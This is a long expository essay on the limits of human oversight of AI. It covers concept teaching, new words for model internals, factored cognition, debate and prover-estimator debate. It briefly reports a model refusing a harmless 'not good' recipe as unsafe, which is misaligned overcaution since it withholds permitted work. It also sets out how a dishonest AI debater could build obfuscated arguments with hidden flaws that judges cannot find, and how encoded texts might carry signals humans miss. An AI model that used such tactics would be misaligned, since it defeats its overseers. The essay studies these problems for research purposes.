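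The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the results of the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Participants had to arrange pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. About half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging that came from a machine-learned program and some didn't, which made four groups of 19 or 20.

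In the final sorting test, people who had learned merging before sorting ordered the fruit more accurately (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. The researchers had predicted this for merging, because the explained method took no less work than the obvious one.

The order of teaching also seems to have changed how people sorted. The researchers compared each person's weighings with those of 24 computer methods. Of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, two used something like merge sort at least once in training, and nine did in the test. Of the 20 who learned merging first with explanations, seven used something like quicksort, another efficient method, at least once in training, and 13 did in the test.

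But the people who learned sorting first may have done worse because they had more time to forget it. Everyone took the sorting test last, so this group did the merging lessons between their sorting practice and the test. Ai and colleagues accept that they couldn't rule out effects of this kind.

### Predicting a program without following it

Michie wanted people to be able to follow a program's operation, but for some purposes they may only need to predict its results. A recent experiment shows that people can sometimes do this with programs far outside the human window. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people, about 50 per algorithm, to predict how 25 algorithms would rank political posts on social media.

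Each participant saw a feed of posts ordered from the algorithm's highest-ranked to its lowest, but no description of how the algorithm worked. They practised guessing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and found out after each guess whether they were right. They then made more guesses without feedback.

Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm's concept was *available* (it easily comes to mind), *compact* (people treat it as one idea) and *aligned* (people and the algorithm apply it in the same way). Ranking by number of likes meets all three conditions. Ranking by the proportion of commas is not available, because hardly anyone would think of it. Ranking well-liked posts by good writing and all other posts by bad writing is not compact, and ranking by likes after adding random errors to the counts is not aligned.

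For the five algorithms that met all the conditions, people's predictions were right 85% of the time on average, and at least 79.6% of the time for each one. For the others, the average was 54% and the highest was 61.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Computational complexity did not explain the difference. People predicted well when a large language model ranked posts by how factual they sounded, and badly when a program simply counted words like "I" and "my".

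So a person can predict the results of a program she could never follow, as long as they match a concept she already has. This helps with many uses of AI, and it makes Michie and Johnston's warning about control look too sweeping. But it helps less when the machine's concept is new.

The failures in this experiment also differ from the failures in chess. "Count the words like 'I' and 'my'" is a short description that anybody could apply. Participants did badly because they had to discover it for themselves, and the researchers could presumably have fixed that by telling them in one sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well people can use a description once they have one. It also made prediction fairly easy, because the two posts in each pair came from near the top and the bottom of the algorithm's ranking.

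People could predict accurately without finding the right concept, because a wrong theory could give many of the same answers. One person ranked shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, though her algorithm used a formula involving likes, retweets and views. People who thought the likes algorithm was counting replies still predicted it correctly, because posts with more likes also had more replies. Only 133 of the 1,250 people described something that closely matched what their algorithm did, and 125 of these had one of the algorithms that met all three conditions.

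An overseer could be misled in the same way. If she has an incorrect idea that matches the machine on ordinary cases, her success with those cases will make her confident, and she will be wrong on unusual ones. Popowski and colleagues note that finding a system's errors often requires knowing something about how it works inside, which their experiment did not test.

### How far small games carry over

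Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the board, and many of those can't occur in a game. It also has a short winning strategy that people already know. Researchers choose games like this because they can be sure a good explanation exists, but a machine's concept might not have one. If it were like the typical concept over 30 yes/no facts, people could look up single cases in a table of a billion entries, but no shorter set of rules could replace the table, so the concept would have no human window.

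The limits of two and four clauses probably don't carry over to other people or tasks. Participants in the Island Game had less than an hour, and most had never seen the game. Leko had a night to think and years of chess behind him, and grandmasters have since learned new ideas from much stronger chess programs. An overseer who works with the same system every day could surely learn more than four clauses, but her system will probably have far more than seven.

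The difference between carrying out a description and understanding it probably matters more in larger systems. Thompson's four million entries were enough to defeat two masters. Friedel reports that computers have since solved every endgame with up to seven pieces, in databases of about 500 trillion positions, and that people find the resulting play completely incomprehensible.

Games also have known right answers, so Ai and colleagues could tell that an explanation had made people perform worse. The bank doesn't know the right answers at first, but it eventually finds out which payments were fraudulent. It could give some clerks the detector's explanations and others only its decisions, then check a few months later which group had made fewer mistakes. The Island Game results are a good reason to run that test before assuming that the explanations help.

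## Shortening descriptions with new words and teaching

If an explanation of the fraud detector is too long for the bank's clerks, the bank can try to shorten it by teaching them new words.

### When a new word pays for itself

The bank analyst uses the word "blick" for a transaction that came between two refunds at the same shop. Her definition has 20 words, so a report that spells out the pattern twice needs 40. Defining "blick" and then using it twice takes 23 words, counting the definition, the word being defined and the two mentions. For a hundred mentions, the totals are 2,000 words without "blick" and 121 with it.

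So the word saves space from its second use, but it saves a reader time only much later, because she first has to learn it well enough to treat it as a single chunk. Suppose this takes half an hour of practice, and the word then saves her five seconds each time she meets it. She has to meet it 360 times to make up the half hour. A clerk who sees the pattern forty times a day would need nine working days, while an auditor who sees it once a month would need thirty years.

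A vocabulary can also be too small. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give an example from logic. The Sheffer stroke, written A ↑ B, means "not both A and B". Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using this symbol alone. But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B", expanded as "if A then B, and if B then A", takes twelve letters instead of two. Using only one symbol leaves less to learn but makes nearly every formula longer.

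### Why people need short descriptions

If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure, but thinking about the colours of the squares can settle the question at once. Each domino covers one black square and one white one. The missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

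*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) uses this puzzle to show how a concept can replace a long search. People can hold only a few things in mind, work slowly and make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, so they put great effort into finding concepts that leave little to check. Asvin G. writes, "Human mathematics is concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak." A mind with more computing power might be content with fewer concepts and more checking.

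Mathematicians met this trade-off when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. The pair reduced an infinite problem to 1,482 configurations, which a computer took over a thousand hours to check. According to Asvin G., other mathematicians accepted the proof only grudgingly because no person could survey the key step, though they didn't doubt the computer's accuracy. They were still dissatisfied after a 1997 proof cut the number of configurations to 633.

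If this is right, an engineer who searches a network for the concept that would make its behaviour easy to explain may find that the network never formed one, because it could work without it. Somebody would then have to invent the concept, as somebody once had to think of colouring the chessboard, and that is harder than translating a concept the network already has.

Asvin G. also thinks that description length misses part of a named concept's value, because people can share the concept and combine it with other concepts. For example, chemists before Mendeleev knew about atomic weights and knew that some elements behave alike. Mendeleev combined these two ideas in his periodic table and used a gap in it to predict the properties of an unknown element. Chemists discovered the element in 1875 and named it gallium.

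Limited memory explains why people need descriptions they can store and use, but Queloz and Beckmann don't think it explains why people prize a handful of elegant principles. They add two social reasons. First, we often have to decide whom to rely on before we have seen much of their work, so it helps if experts can show quickly that they understand something. Second, we learn from each other through conversation and lessons, which can't convey an enormous model. For example, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws that a teacher can explain in one sitting.

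Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off as a quantity for a learner to minimise:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

L(M) is the length of the learner's model of some subject, and L(D|M) is the length of the data the model fails to predict, which the learner must record separately. The number λ sets how much weight the model's length gets in the total. Suppose the bank can choose between a network of 8 million bits that leaves 10,000 bits of its payment data unexplained, and a set of rules of 20,000 bits that leaves 500,000 unexplained. With λ = 1, the rules have the lower total, 520,000 against about 8 million. With λ = 0.01, the network does, with 90,000 against about 500,000. A clerk who has to learn the model needs a high λ, while a computer with plenty of storage can use a very low one.

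Queloz and Beckmann expect training that rewards only accurate prediction to produce *opaque understanding*, meaning a model that predicts well but is too complicated for people to inspect or teach. Their account of how human understanding came to be so compressed is a philosophical hypothesis, which they support with examples rather than experiments. It also has to explain how some people, such as master craftsmen, understand things they can't state.

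They distinguish understanding from compression. A stenographer could have halved the length of Brahe's records with shorthand and learned nothing about planets. Similarly, the bank's engineer could shorten her six million clauses by writing "NS" for "new shop", but the clerk wouldn't understand them any better.

### How much existing words capture

Before coining words for a machine's concepts, researchers need to know how well existing words can describe them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured this for some of Anthropic's Claude models. As a language model processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer of the network updates. For each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how changes to the internal state would affect the model's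 tendency to produce that token, then or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to get one direction of change for each token.

They then approximated internal states as sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. These sums never accounted for more than 10% of a state's variation. For the model's representations of particular concepts, sums of 16 directions typically accounted for 6 or 7%.

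This small part has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they altered its internal state to swap the sport it had chosen for another, such as rugby for soccer. When they swapped only the verbal part of the two representations, the new sport (or country, or animal) was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they changed only the rest by the same amount, this happened in 5% of trials.

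These percentages don't show that 90% of what happens inside the model is beyond words, because they measure variation in the numbers and don't count concepts. The method also looks for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes two words, such as "light blue". Some of the remainder may be routine tracking that is easy to describe, like the number of characters in a line.

One of their own experiments shows that the model can use a property with a familiar name without the name appearing in the verbal part. The model read a passage that called for an adjective next and correctly supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the top tokens while it read. The word did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, though the model used the same property both times. So people may be able to put a concept into words even when the model isn't ready to.

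Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, work with whole descriptions instead of single tokens. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One converts an internal state into text, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The difference between the two states measures how much of the original the text did not convey. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, credits Slava Chalnev with inventing the method independently.

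Even a perfect match wouldn't show that people can get the same information from the text. Because the two models train together, they could settle on meanings that no human reader would guess, perhaps using punctuation or an odd synonym as a signal. Bogdan and colleagues report that the texts read as plausible interpretations, but a plausible text can still carry its information in something other than its ordinary meaning. One way to check is to have a person rewrite each text in her own words and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

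### Training a new word into a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words to discuss each other's concepts. Despite the title, they agree that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but they object that the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house whenever we wanted to mention one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

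They think a good new word has to be neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. They also hope that new words will discourage people from reading too much into what they find in a network. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded people that the network's category might differ from ours.

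A language model represents every token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word, start with a copy of an existing word's embedding, and use the new word in a set of prompts. Each prompt is paired with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding, making the model more likely to give the first kind of response than the second. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

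In one test, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words." A small model from Google's Gemma family never reached the requested length with the ordinary word. With the new word, it reached that length much more often, though the extra text didn't always add much. For example, one tiramisu recipe that met its target warns against using too little mascarpone and then against using too much.

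Another word was meant to make answers more varied. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding it within ten attempts, but Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after a hundred attempts its average chance was about 20%. That is roughly the chance of success if it only ever tried two of the nine numbers. The new word made the guesses much more varied and success much more likely.

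Both of these words convey a human idea to a machine. An overseer usually needs words that convey a machine's idea to a human, and Hewitt and colleagues tried one example. They had Gemma score its own responses from 1 to 5, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 when they asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good, Gemma refused on the ground that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes.

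They found that Gemma tends to give low scores to refusals and to answers that dispute the premise of a question, even when they are justified. Anyone who relies on a model to grade answers would want to know this. But a person could have noticed it by reading the scored answers, so it isn't clear how much the new word added.

### Asking a model to explain its new words

In a second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a slightly larger Gemma model what its new words meant. They had trained seven words, each on 2,100 examples. They asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what responses of that kind are like, and also asked nearly the same questions without the new word. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a single instruction. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms.

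They tested these descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring how far Gemma's behaviour moved towards the training examples. For instance, Gemma's normal answers had 42.9 sentences on average, and the examples for the single-sentence word had 1.2. A description that brought Gemma's average down to 1.2 would close the whole gap and score 100%. A score above 100% means Gemma went further than the examples.

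| Behaviour in the training examples | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a description in ordinary English had almost as much effect as the trained word. This is encouraging, but all seven behaviours have short English names that the researchers knew in advance, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that have no such name.

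The worst long description was for the word that made Gemma say "like" all the time. Anyone could describe this behaviour in a few words after reading some examples. A concept may therefore be easy to describe even when a model that uses it fails to describe it.

The synonyms also seem to reflect the embedding each new word started from, perhaps more than what was learned in training. The researchers started the "like" word from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The words for flattery and for wrong answers also started from "single", and their synonyms included "unique" and "tiny".

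Some descriptions worked on machines without making sense to people. In an early experiment with the single-sentence word, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. The researchers thought this was a failure until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A clerk who read that a detector flags "lack" payments would not know which payments those were.

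Long descriptions can mislead as well. The one for wrong answers was an instruction for Gemma to be confused or unhelpful, or to reply with a random word or string of characters. It scored 127%, presumably because nonsense counts as a very wrong answer. A reader would expect gibberish and might believe a fluent but false answer. The test measures whether a description produces the target behaviour in a model, not whether a person can learn from it what the behaviour is.

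Hewitt and colleagues also trained a new word for a concept closer to a machine's own. A response counted as "likely" if Gemini gave it a higher probability than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. People can now ask for a likely answer and often get one, but this doesn't tell them which answers Gemini would give a higher probability. They are in a similar position to Hofweber's humans, who have the aliens' word "wallereanesfsa" but can't tell which things it applies to.

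*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers, acknowledges that the researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had found traces of human ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim explain that Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that were new to people but teachable.

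They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones. To test whether a pattern could be taught, they trained another network on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that network then chose better moves in new positions. They also filtered out patterns that human games already seemed to contain.

They then worked with four grandmasters, each of whom has won a world championship of some kind. The players first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices in those positions, they tried new ones, and all four improved.

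This is a much harder case than the Island Game, and it is impressive that top players of a game studied for centuries could still learn from a machine. But all four players were taught, so there was no untaught player to compare them with. Part of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles, or from an easier second set. The players were also exceptional, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe them as having a better chance than most people of grasping AlphaZero's strategies.

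The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a definition in words, so a concept with no usable description may still be learnable. This fits Asvin G.'s view that people become fluent in a concept mainly by seeing many examples of its use. But the players' better moves don't prove that they had the same concept as AlphaZero, because a slightly different idea could lead to the same moves.

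The filter for teachability limits what we can conclude about AlphaZero as a whole. Schut and colleagues showed that very strong players can learn some of its concepts, but they had first removed the ones that looked hard to teach. People might be able to learn some of the removed concepts with more examples or a better explanation than the pupil network received. Others might be beyond anyone, and some may not be real concepts at all. This matters for oversight because an overseer can't choose to supervise only the teachable concepts.

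### Teaching by conversation

A written explanation has to suit many readers, so most of them read things they already know. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversation instead. The language model would track what a particular person knows and where she is confused, and help her build an accurate picture of how the model works.

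They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. In a hypothetical example, a chess tutor based on AlphaZero finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The tutor introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", designs puzzles for the player, and answers questions about them. It only has to explain what this player doesn't already know, which may be far shorter than a description that starts from the rules of chess.

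Kim and colleagues don't recommend this for high-stakes uses where the model may be deceptive, because it depends on the model's cooperation. A conversation can also leave out important behaviour without either side noticing. They think methods for inspecting a model's internals suit such cases better, though they suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal state and check whether its explanations match the effects.

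They also admit that this kind of teaching is hard to evaluate. The learner's replies partly determine what she is taught, so two people may get quite different lessons from the same system. A natural test is to have her predict what the system will do in new cases. But in the experiment with ranked posts, some people predicted well with a wrong theory, so the bank should test its clerks on payments where the most likely misunderstandings would lead to wrong predictions.

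### Learning the words in order

Even with conversation and new words, people have to learn some things before others. The analyst's forty definitions take under four minutes to read, but if the auditor needs half an hour to become fluent in each, she needs twenty hours in total. She can't begin with the fortieth because each definition uses the one before. The order also matters in practice, since people who learned to merge before they learned to sort were more accurate at sorting.

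An early mistake also affects everything built on it. If the auditor misremembers the tenth term, she may misapply the thirty terms that depend on it.

This example happens to have a shortcut, because one sentence about every second transaction describes the fortieth term. A good teacher would look for such a shortcut before starting on the list. Without one, the auditor has to learn all forty terms, and if engineers retrain the detector in the meantime, some of the terms she has learned may no longer describe anything it does.

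## Dividing a long description among people and machines

If an auditor needs twenty hours to learn forty terms, she may never have time to learn all of a large rule. But perhaps she doesn't need to, if other people can each read part of it. A clerk can read about sixty of the six million clauses in two minutes, so 100,000 clerks could read all of them in that time. Each would report whether any of her sixty clauses applied to the payment. Then 1,667 supervisors would read the clerks' reports, sixty each, 28 managers would read the supervisors' reports, and one person would read the managers'. The bank would have its answer in eight minutes, though nobody would have read more than one part in 100,000 of the rule.

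No bank would hire that many clerks, but language models could do most of the reading. Dividing the rule is this easy only if each clause can be applied without the others. If the rule has nested exceptions, a clause in one clerk's batch may cancel a clause in another's without either clerk knowing.

### Splitting a question into parts

*Factored cognition* means solving a problem by splitting it into parts that people can work on separately, splitting those again if they are still too big, and combining the answers. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call a part *self-contained* if someone can do it without knowing what the larger task is. Ordinary teams rarely work like this. The engineer who designs a car's battery knows she is helping to build a car, but someone working on a self-contained part of a physics problem might not know it has anything to do with physics.

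Researchers became interested in this because of a plan for training AI systems called *iterated amplification*. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea at OpenAI, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021). Engineers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers a larger question by giving parts of it to that model, and the engineers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. After enough rounds, the latest model should imitate a tree of people, each doing only a small task.

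A small tree shows what can go wrong. Suppose the detector has blocked a 900-euro payment, and a manager must decide whether to release it. She knows the amount and gives each of three clerks one question.

| Person | Question | What she looks at | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | Has this customer used this shop before? | The customer's past payments | Yes, twice |
| Clerk B | Does the customer have 900 euros? | The account balance | Yes |
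| Clerk C | Has anyone reported this shop for fraud? | Complaints to the bank | No |
| Manager | Should we release the payment? | The three answers above | Yes |

It is hard to divide up a concept well without understanding it first. All three clerks are right, but the manager has just sent 900 euros to a thief. The thief made both earlier payments, of one euro each, the night before to test the card. Clerk A could see the size and timing of those payments, but she didn't know about the 900 euros and had no reason to mention them. The manager knew about the 900 euros but never saw the small payments. She could have asked about their size and timing only if she had already suspected that they mattered.

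Some concepts are easy to divide among people. One is "an odd number of these thirty answers are yes", which was very long as a list of clauses. Six clerks could each take five answers and report only whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The total is odd whenever an odd number of clerks report "odd".

Dividing the work doesn't help with a typical concept over thirty yes/no facts. Suppose one clerk sees the first fifteen facts and another sees the rest. The first clerk may see any of 32,768 combinations. For almost every concept, any two of them lead to different decisions for some values of the other fifteen facts. She therefore can't leave anything out of her report, and the manager still has to take in all thirty facts and look them up in a table with a billion entries.

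### Trials with people

Goldhaber and Evans tested a simple version of this in 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers, using mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the puzzle before. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so some of the chains may have been too short. Goldhaber and Evans didn't make a rigorous comparison with solo work, and they think people might do better with practice.

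One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending her whole turn reading it. She made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which she could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle without fixing a one-line bug. Together they had almost seven hours, but each person had at most ten minutes to understand both the problem and the program, which finding a bug often requires.

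The research organisation Ought (2020) split the evaluation of arguments among judges who each saw only one step. Without splitting, judges did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better when Ought split the arguments into one or two levels of steps. But the judges often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their verdicts. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only one to five steps.

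These trials are small, and language models could now handle far more parts than a few dozen people could. More labour would reduce the effect of disagreements between judges, since the researchers could average more verdicts. But more labour wouldn't have helped the manager with the 900-euro payment, because no one asked the right question.

### Debate

Checking every part of a long argument is wasteful if people disagree about only one part. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who won. Engineers would train the systems to win, hoping that telling the truth is the best way to do so.

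*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to some software, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The writer defends the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, which relies on a library of other people's code. The writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. Now the judge only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the software.

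Chess shows why following a single branch can be enough. Looking 30 moves ahead in the endgame of queen against rook means considering about 10⁷⁴ lines of play. But if two perfect players play the position out, a spectator who knows only the rules can see whether the queen wins by watching one game of at most 61 moves, counting both players' moves. She can ignore the other lines because either player would have chosen a better move if there had been one.

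A long calculation works in a similar way. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a trillion steps and also states the intermediate result at the halfway point. The other debater says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After 40 rounds they are down to one step, which the judge checks. (This doesn't rescue every long argument. The first-order proof of Boolos's inference would need a number of rounds equal to a tower of 65,535 twos.)

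PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that in theory a judge whose work is limited in the same way can settle any such problem by watching a debate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports an extension to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions may have exponentially long proofs. It uses *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which branch the debate later followed, so it can't reinterpret an earlier statement to suit that branch.

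### Flaws that nobody can find

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, like the perfect chess players. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems to see what happens without that power. Their first online judges were often careless. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly, so that the judges would be attentive, and who got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would still need help with the physics.

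They fixed several problems with the rules but not the one they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal mistake in it without either debater knowing where it is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say there must be an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor in a reasonable time. Quick tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it is prime can pick a suitable number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors.

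They think a judge might see through this trick, but they give a general method. To defend a false claim F, choose some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong. Each assertion can be split again in a similar way, and exactly one assertion is false at every stage. There are 1,024 assertions after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. A judge who checks a thousand of the million at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

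The judge can't reject long arguments whenever someone says they contain a hidden mistake, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out. For the claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

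One explanation for why errors in long arguments are hard to find is that experts and laypeople have different concepts. An expert may be right to be 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Her concepts keep her own reasoning short, and she may trust them because of long experience. If she restates the argument in simpler terms, it becomes much longer, and its structure may no longer let her use her concepts to spot mistakes. Similarly, an AI might know that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the error in a long argument made of human concepts.

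Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw when the conclusion is wrong. That happens if the argument is short enough for us to check most of it, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these. Barnes adds in a comment that iterated amplification has the same weakness, since its tree of questions can include some that the model doesn't know how to answer.

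### Letting the critic be unsure

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument, which gives up the main advantage of debate. They and several colleagues then proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake.

One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it was wrong, with more points for larger errors.

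Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. The prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, and a person judges whether the subclaim is true. The prover gains 0.1 points if it is true, which has a 90% chance, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" is no better, so on average the prover gains nothing from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

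Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result. Whatever strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't tell from the truth on average, and it doesn't need much more computing power than the prover. Their construction needs the correct answers, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not how to build one, and training would have to find it. The limit on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. They assume that *q* is small, because this factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

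An honest prover needs to know whether each subclaim it might have to defend is true. It also needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the argument depends on any one subclaim.

They give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. If there are 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and ten of these would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so the argument is 4-stable. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%, even if the mistakes tend to occur together.

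An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, there might always be exactly one faulty step, which would make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Obfuscated arguments have this form, but so do most mathematical proofs.

Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say they need stability for usefulness, not safety. If the AI's only argument for a true answer is unstable, people won't be able to rely on that answer.

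The guarantees also apply to averages, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. Even with a stable argument, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about a million debates. Choosing at random among ten subclaims at each level would take about ten billion.

The authors corrected the main theorem after three of them found a mistake in how an earlier version defined stability. They report that experiments with language models as debaters and judges have shown some positive signs, but their paper is theoretical. Nobody knows yet how often the arguments that matter for overseeing AI are stable.

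### An account too long to read

In a debate, each answer needs its own argument. It might be more efficient to write down once what the AI has learned about the world and let people consult that record. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a proposal of this kind by Christiano.

In her example, all the huskies in a set of labelled dog photographs happen to be standing on snow. A network trained on these photographs might learn that a husky is any dog with a lot of white at the bottom of the picture, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. A person who saw the same photographs would think it much more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

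*Imitative generalisation* uses this human judgement to choose between written instructions for labelling the photographs. For each candidate set of instructions *z*, it computes the score

log P(*z*) + the sum of log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) over all the labelled photographs

P(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the instructions *z*. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is how likely she thinks the label *y* is for the photograph *x* if the instructions are right. Snow and fluffiness fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both, and the instructions she finds more plausible score higher. In practice, models would imitate her judgements so that a computer could compare many candidate instructions. People would then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and a final model would learn to label photographs as they do.

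If a model has learned far more than any person, *z* would have to describe everything the model has learned that might matter. Barnes says that a person might take impractically long to read such a text. She hopes amplification or debate could help by having another AI read the text and show the person the relevant parts.

The person then has to trust the reader. If it shows her three passages from a text of twenty million words, she can't tell whether a fourth would have changed her mind. An opposing AI could point out the missing passage, but only if it knew where to look, which is the same difficulty as with obfuscated arguments. Barnes notes that the reader would itself have to be *aligned*, meaning it really tries to do what people want.

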